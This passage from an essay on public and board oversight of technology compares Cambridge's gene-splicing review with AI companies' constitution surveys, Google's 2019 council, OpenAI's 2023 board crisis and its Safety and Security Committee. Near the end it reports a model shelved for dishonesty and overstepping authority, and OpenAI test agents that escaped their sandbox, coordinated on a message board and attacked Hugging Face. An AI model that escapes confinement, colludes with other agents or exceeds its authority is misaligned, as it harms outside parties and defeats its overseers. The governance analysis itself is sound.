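Companies also came to prefer settled rules to none. Biogen's managers noted that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". The Genetics Institute first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, the city would not issue a permit, and the company left. When Biogen applied to expand in Cambridge in 1982, nobody came to object, though this was probably due in part to the promise of jobs and not only to the earlier hearings.

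### The federal committee

The NIH guidelines came from the agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which at first consisted mainly of biomedical researchers. At the end of 1978 the government enlarged the committee and added public members, among them Krimsky from the Cambridge board. From then on, people from outside biology could question proposals before the committee gave its advice.

But the committee still only advised the director of the NIH, who made the decisions. The NIH paid for much of the research it was regulating, a milder version of the conflict that had troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. It enforced its guidelines through its grants, so a company that took no federal money could ignore them, and Congress never extended them to private firms. Cambridge's ordinance applied to companies because it was a law. Adding laypeople to the federal committee could not give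 the NIH guidelines the same force.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model learns by comparing possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. The company had chosen those principles itself, but in 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what would happen if the public chose them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, for rules for an AI chatbot. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, and the researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

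The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups by opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' agreement rates. If everyone in the larger group but only 40% of the smaller group supports a statement, about 79% of all participants are in favour, yet the score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. The statement fails because the cut-off is roughly 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because a large minority that votes together can block a statement. Objections from a small minority are not enough to do so. If 5% of each group objects, the score is still 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90.

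About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in mathematics and language tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to opinion questions were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their opinions.

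The study could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far such models follow any specific principle. Both models in the study were test versions, and Anthropic decided what to do with the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

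In 2023 OpenAI gave ten projects about a million dollars in total to experiment with "democratic inputs to AI", according to CryptoRank's *OpenAI establishes Collective Alignment team to harness public insights for AI development*. The new team then ran a larger exercise, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty prompts. OpenAI wanted to compare their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had an AI model rank the same answers according to the model's reading of the Spec, which the participants did not review themselves. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy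 theories.

Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a vendor's summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to narrower audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed. The reason for the refusal was a good one, since people who rank single answers cannot see what happens when a model produces millions of them. But OpenAI did not put that concern to the participants and ask again, or check the final proposals with them.

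A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined why people preferred one answer to another, using criteria that participants in the original exercise had written or rated. Scores based on these criteria correctly predicted a given person's preference between two new answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's overall ranking about 75% of the time. An average can hide a lot of conflict, though. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. The study produced a public dataset and a way to measure models, but OpenAI was free to act on them or not.

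### Behaviour and permission

These AI exercises collected public views on what developers should want their models to do, but not on whether a particular model could be trusted to do it. Even if nearly everyone in OpenAI's survey had agreed that a model should be honest about its actions, that would not have settled whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Cambridge board had to decide whether Harvard's proposed work was safe enough for the people living nearby, and the council could act on its answer. The board did not have to say what gene splicing was for. In terms of the B / (B + L) example, its members left the universities' grants out of B and counted the residents' losses in L. An AI company could similarly ask a citizens' panel what evidence the company should have before it lets a model do its own research unsupervised. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked anything like this in the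 exercises above.

### Objections to lay panels

An obvious objection to lay panels is that they are slow. The Cambridge moratorium lasted six months, and an AI company can release several models in that time. Citizens could instead set conditions once and leave a permanent body to apply them, as Cambridge did, but conditions go out of date. Cambridge wrote its 1977 ordinance for research laboratories and had to revise it within four years because companies wanted to grow bacteria in far larger quantities. Rules for AI would probably need revising much sooner.

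OpenAI tried to save time by having a model propose changes from the survey data, but this missed things that a human researcher noticed, such as participants' wish for models to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI also admitted that a process with many automated parts might not be legitimate enough, because people find it harder to understand.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Cambridge board could question biologists who understood Harvard's plans and opposed them, and the federal guidelines were public. The developer of an unreleased AI model owns most of the evidence about it and employs most of the people who know it. A panel could see confidential results if its members promised not to reveal them, but then it could not fully explain its decision to the public. Embedded evaluators might help by testifying, as far as their contracts allowed.

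A panel's organisers can also influence its answer by choosing the question. Sullivan's remit focused on containment and accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse, including bioterrorism. Huang and colleagues rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send messages, so whether they should report illegal activity is now a practical question. OpenAI selected its prompts in advance and acknowledged that this had shaped the feedback.

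Letting participants write their own proposals reduces the problem, and so does publishing the data, as both teams did. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that people may accept principles they disagree with if the procedure for choosing them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. A company that sets the question, edits the answers and decides which ones to adopt has a clear advantage, even if it acts in good faith.

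The last issue is the size of the panel. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, but it mostly captures first impressions. Advocates of deliberation care more about what people think after hearing the arguments. A citizens' assembly is meant to find this out by having people chosen by lot question witnesses and discuss the issue over several days. Belgium held one on AI in 2024 with 60 members.

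Even a group too small for a good opinion poll can include most points of view. Suppose one resident in ten lives close to a laboratory. If the city chose nine people at random, there would be a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of them lived near it. With 60 people, the chance would be about 0.2%. Sullivan avoided this problem by deliberately picking his nine members from different parts of the city, but residents then had to trust his choices.

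## Two company bodies that did not last: Google's council in 2019 and OpenAI's board in 2023

Unlike the Cambridge review board, which drew its authority from an elected council, a body inside an AI company usually has only the authority that the company gives it. Two of the best-known did not last. Google closed its council of outside advisers in April 2019, nine days after announcing it. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and four days later agreed to take him back.

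### Google's outside council

Google adopted a set of AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss the hardest questions the principles raised. Walker (2019), the company's head of global affairs, named eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Two other members were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

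Google planned four council meetings in 2019 and a public report summarising the discussions. Facial recognition and fairness in machine learning were likely topics, though Reuters (2019) quoted Walker as wanting to "see what agenda they want to set". Choosing its own topics would have given the council a little independence. But Google did not promise to show it products before launch or to respond to its advice, and the members could not delay anything.

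Acquisti resigned on 30 March, saying that the council was not the right forum for him. Two days later a group of employees published a letter asking Google to remove James because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported almost a thousand signatories, including academics and people from other companies. More than 2,000 employees eventually signed. Floridi said publicly that appointing James had been a mistake, while Bryson defended her own decision to stay. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement saying that it was ending the council, which could not work as intended "in the current environment".

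The council had never met, so nobody could judge it by its results or by the way it worked. It could have only what Schmidt calls input legitimacy, which depended entirely on who its eight members were. Google (2019) had presented them as "a diverse set of perspectives". Republican politicians were already accusing Google of political bias, and a council without a prominent conservative would have looked one-sided to many Americans. James's seat gave those Americans a reason to trust the council, but it also gave the employees a reason to reject it. They argued that AI systems already served transgender people badly, and that someone who opposed legal protections for transgender people should not be advising on fairness.

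By then Google had no good choice. Dropping James would have confirmed conservatives' suspicions, and keeping her would probably have led more members to leave and brought more protests. Google might have put up with that for a council that did something it needed, but this one only gave advice.

Google had also picked every member itself, so people read each choice as a statement of the company's values. People more easily accept a member they dislike if that member was chosen by lottery or nominated by an outside body. Sullivan also picked the Cambridge board himself, but he deliberately avoided people known for taking sides. James later complained in the *Washington Post* that her critics had attacked her character instead of debating her.

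### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google supposedly already had an AI ethics board. DeepMind's founders had asked for one as a condition of selling their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014. Google never published its members' names. According to a *Forbes* article from March 2019, excerpted by Currier (2019), the board "remains shrouded in mystery". Outsiders could not object to its members, as they did to those of the 2019 council, but they also had no reason to trust the board.

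DeepMind's founders wanted more than an ethics board, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for greater autonomy. One idea was a legal structure like those used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. It planned for a council made up mostly of its own executives to review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

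DeepMind's founders were in their strongest position before the sale to Google. Afterwards, they were asking Google to give up control of a company it had bought, while DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and relied on Google for money and computing power, so Google had little reason to agree. OpenAI, by contrast, put a non-profit in control before taking large sums from investors.

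### What OpenAI's board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors' legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity.

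Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed Sutskever's. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. Sutskever later said in a deposition that he had waited for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

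OpenAI's board had far more formal power than Google's council, but it depended on Altman for information. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the non-profit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", and that this structure required the company's leaders to keep the directors informed.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models and features before release. It was closer to alignment decisions than the non-profit board was. Three separate claims about it are easy to confuse.

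The earliest dates from the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Another is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the warning signs that led them to dismiss him. The test is the clearest case of a company bypassing the panel, although the company was Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

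The last claim comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department did not think a new model needed the panel's review. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, citing the *New Yorker*, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati now runs a competing company, but her account is specific and she gave it under penalty of perjury.

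In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer for Musk went further and alleged in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School testifying for Musk. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But as The Mendocino Voice makes clear, he was assuming that the allegation was true, and Murati's testimony does not establish that it was.

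The three claims show that communication between the panel and the board was weak, though none shows that OpenAI released a dangerous model. The directors heard about the panel's decisions from the chief executive, who was responsible for the products under review. If the panel had sent its decisions directly to the directors, Altman could not have misreported them, and Toner would have known at once how many changes it had approved.

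### Why the directors acted

The directors' complaint was mostly about Altman's honesty. In a May 2024 interview, quoted in *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO*, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, he presented himself as a director with no financial interest but did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. Altman said that he did not profit from the fund.

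Toner admitted that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, so the directors' case depended on many incidents taken together, which Sutskever collected. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that his document ran to 52 pages and that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that he sent secret memos to three fellow directors in the autumn of 2023. He told one of them that Altman should not "have his finger on the button".

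The conflict escalated over a research paper Toner had co-written, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of its rival Anthropic. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. If he had succeeded, his opponents would have had only a three-to-two majority, which one new director friendly to him could have ended. That may help explain why they moved so fast.

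### Five days in November

The four directors voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They told him by video call on Friday and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed.

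Altman went home and set up what he called a "government-in-exile", according to Farrow and Marantz's article, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. In a tense call the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." McCauley testified that the directors meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

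On Saturday an executive told staff in a memo that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", but offered no other explanation. Investors began pressing the board to bring Altman back. Many of the staff also stood to lose a great deal of money, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

During the weekend the directors explored a merger with Anthropic, a company founded by people who had left OpenAI, which had recently given an outside trust a say in choosing its directors, but no merger followed. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday, after talks with him failed, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

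This meant OpenAI's staff could now leave without having to look for another job. They could follow Altman to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to much of its technology and was offering to hire them all. On Monday they published a letter threatening to do so unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

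Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the three outsiders could legally have held out, because Altman and Brockman had left the board and the outsiders still had a majority of three to one. Instead, they agreed late on Tuesday 21 November that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors won two concessions: Altman agreed to an independent investigation, and neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back immediately. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

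### The review and the later testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not a full report. According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without warning any of the main people affected, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

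This contrast between trust and safety is too sharp. Stokel-Walker (2026) also draws it in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, and Shear had also written that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. But a director who is told that a safety panel approved three changes when it approved one has a problem of both trust and safety, because she no longer knows which checks took place. Toner made much the same point to the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, saying that the directors were not getting the information they needed to make sure that the company was doing the right thing.

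Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* reports that in December 2023 Toner would not explain the board's decision. In May 2024 she and McCauley defended it in the *Economist*. BGR quotes their claim that senior leaders had brought "grave concerns" to the board, including about a "toxic culture of lying". Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports their conclusion that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public without regulation. Taylor replied by pointing to the law firm's findings and to how many employees had wanted Altman back.

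Much more about the dismissal came out in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. McCauley told the jury that Altman had resisted oversight and that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to building safe AI. Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he had never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

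In November 2026 Toner was asked on the Verge's *Decoder* podcast whether she would make the same decision again. She answered "of course", according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), and said that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said that things are in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, which is why she wants different structures with more people involved.

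### Did the board have real power?

The board's power may have existed only on paper, and Altman has come close to saying so. California Insider reports that a lawyer at the trial confronted him with his earlier remark about the board's legal ability to fire him, that "in practice it didn't quite work". He had called that a governance failure. In court he added that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. This is accurate but does little to explain why the board did so.

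The best evidence for this reading is that Murati and Sutskever both supported Altman's return. They had supplied much of the case against him and knew it better than almost anyone, so they would have learned nothing new from a fuller explanation. Murati believed that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, and Sutskever also feared a collapse. Money mattered too. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to Arise News. That figure reflects the company's later growth, but it suggests how much senior staff stood to lose if the company failed.

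The other reading is that the directors had real power and used it badly. They gave employees one vague sentence of explanation and refused to elaborate over the weekend. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would publicly support the decision. They also gave almost no warning to Microsoft, which was better able to help Altman than anyone else.

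The directors had reasons for secrecy. Toner has said that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. Explaining the decision in detail might have exposed Murati, who had given them some of their evidence and was now running the company. But the first reason no longer applied once they had dismissed him. They could also have hired an outside lawyer beforehand to test Sutskever's evidence and then published a summary that named no sources, though that would have taken weeks and risked a leak.

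The two readings are hard to separate because Murati and Sutskever changed sides after the revolt had begun, and the board's silence had helped to start it. If the directors had published their reasons on Friday, more employees might have waited, and the company might have looked less likely to collapse. But no explanation could have replaced Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft did not stay neutral; if it had, the directors might have survived a fight with a popular chief executive. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* includes a comment, made after Nadella's testimony, that Microsoft was "instrumental" both in Altman's return and in choosing the new board.

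The new directors changed the board's expertise as well as its loyalties. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. The company later set up a Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release.

The old board never tried the smaller step of ordering OpenAI to delay one model until the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Employees would probably have had less reason to revolt over a delayed product than over the loss of their chief executive, and Microsoft less reason to hire them. But the directors would have needed to know about a release in advance, and they did not know about ChatGPT's.

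## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI had a new board that was unlikely to dismiss Sam Altman again. The board could still hold back a product without dismissing him, and in 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee that soon gained this power. Two state attorneys general later wrote the committee into the terms on which OpenAI could restructure its business. Its main powers are therefore set out in a signed agreement that anyone can read, but much less is publicly known about how it has used them.

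### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI (2024) announced the first version of the committee on 28 May, when it had just begun training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led it. The other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman would therefore help to write recommendations about the safety of his own products and then consider them again as a member of the full board.

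The committee recommended, among other things, that it become independent, and the board agreed. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named a new chair, Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. The membership list no longer included Altman, Taylor or any employee.

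Company leaders would now brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. That phrase left some doubt about whether the committee could hold back a model that the rest of the board, including Altman, wanted to release.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Around the same time, OpenAI was planning to free its business from the control of its non-profit parent, but it first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of non-profits incorporated in her state, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. Rob Bonta supervises charitable assets held in California. Under pressure from both, OpenAI kept the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became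 OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

The commitments that OpenAI made in return appear in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) of the California Attorney General's Office and, in very similar terms, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

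- It belongs to the foundation, and it oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, in the development of models as well as their deployment.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
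- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and sees the information its directors regularly receive.
- The company must provide the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

The power to overrule the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is especially useful for alignment decisions, because the thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model could stay below all of them and still mislead its users about what it had done.

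The approval right is harder to interpret. A right to approve normally means that nothing happens until the holder agrees, but the California agreement describes this one as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and that practice was looser. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, company leaders decide what to do with the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The company's 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, does not describe a stronger role for the committee.

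If the committee has only a veto, a release could go ahead because its members were too busy or badly informed to object in time. The contract should show whether it has only a veto. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had to give a copy of the contract to California's attorney general but had not published it by September 2026. Not For Private Gain is a campaign that includes staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI.

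It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The strongest order either agreement mentions is halting a release. Since the committee's remit includes development, it could presumably demand better safeguards for training, and the approval right may go further.

The arrangement has some legal protection. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI must also warn the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority, though it doesn't need his permission. But the foundation's control of the company depends on a special class of shares, which the foundation's board is free to give up. OpenAI has told employees that it expects to be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive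 a public listing.

### The rule that only the mission counts

Both agreements require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. The California text forbids them to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and applies the same rule to everything the committee's members do in that role. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called this a critical requirement.

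The formula for acceptable risk, B / (B + L), gave a limit of 10% for a benefit of 1 and a loss of 9. If half of that benefit is profit for shareholders, directors who follow the rule leave it out, and their limit falls to 0.5 / 9.5, or about 5%. They would hold back a model with a 7% chance of misalignment, which a board that counted the profit would release.

Profit can still influence decisions made for the sake of the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The foundation also funds its charitable work from its stake in the company, which CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. A delay that lowers the company's value therefore leaves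 less for medical research and other grants that serve the mission. Outsiders cannot distinguish a director who reasons this way from one who is protecting shareholders.

Someone also has to decide which questions count as safety and security. A model that can carry out cyberattacks raises such questions, but a Pentagon contract might too, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's. If management can label a decision commercial, the rule for safety and security decisions doesn't apply to it, and the committee may never see it. When the campaign reported in September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it makes this distinction.

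### Two boards with nearly the same members

At the start of September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation can remove the company's directors, but nine of the ten people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their fellow board members.

Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer through its chatbot service Poe. The two newest directors run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. OpenAI's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence. A customer such as Quora benefits when OpenAI releases better models quickly, but it would suffer if one of them misbehaved on its service.

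The overlap may also help, because directors who sit on the company's board routinely hear about budgets, products and launch dates. The old board had suffered from knowing too little about the company's plans. A committee of outsiders only would be more independent, but it would depend more on what management chose to tell it.

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed an eleventh director, Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now standard technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

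His appointment gave the foundation a second director who is not on the company's board, as both agreements required by late October. California's wording, "at least one current NFP director", could mean that an existing foundation director had to leave the company's board, but Delaware's requires only that two foundation directors not sit on it. If the members OpenAI named in 2024 are still serving, the committee now has five, and three of them, still a majority, sit on both boards.

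Christiano also continues to work for the US government, as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals apply only to his government work, so he can take part in any committee decision. Because of them, the government loses a leading expert's help with testing every company's models.

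In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

He may still vote for most releases, because his estimates are for AI development as a whole, and holding back one OpenAI model may barely affect them if a competitor soon releases something similar. He thinks that an acceptable level of risk would need coordination within and between countries, which no company committee can order. If OpenAI published his votes, people could compare them with the view of the risk he stated before voting. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results",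 but so far outsiders can verify very little of what his own committee does.

### Delayed, released and shelved models

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

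The testimony is important because the old board never used its authority in this way. But Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, why and for how long. His description would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test result or a month's delay because a model had deceived its testers. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked them to give up much. The word "requested" suggests persuasion, though a committee seldom has to give orders when everyone knows it can say no.

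OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 after classing its ability to carry out cyberattacks as critical, the top level in the Preparedness Framework. A Chinese news report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), says the committee has the final say on OpenAI's releases, including Astra. If this is right, the committee must have approved Astra or at least chosen not to stop it, but outsiders can't tell from this whether its members disagreed or attached conditions.

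The committee also had no settled standard to apply. The existing framework didn't set out safeguards for a model at the critical level, so OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that Astra got there before the update and that OpenAI was improvising its protections. The company had paused some of its work on Astra in August until it could meet stricter security requirements, and promised to update the framework. Still, the committee had to decide how good the safeguards needed to be as well as whether they worked. The committee may be partly to blame, since OpenAI had announced in 2024 that it would approve a unified framework with clear criteria for launches.

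Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about its honesty and its habit of overstepping its authority. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones. A customer might reasonably have preferred it, so OpenAI had to judge how much disobedience to accept in exchange for greater persistence.

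The committee exists to check this kind of judgement, but management seems to have made it. Jain works for the company and spoke of the company's own standards, and the CBS News report doesn't mention the committee. The members might have raised objections in private, or executives might have anticipated objections. OpenAI's safety staff might also have stopped the model even if the committee had never existed. The company had other reasons to be careful that month, since its agents had already broken into another company's systems and the public was watching. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a release over alignment, but it is weak evidence about the committee.

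### What the overseers knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 around 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were in an internal cyber security test and were not supposed to have internet access. Employees had noticed signs of trouble for two months. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and press coverage.

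| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that agents from separate test environments were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber security test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired |
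| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber security tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible |

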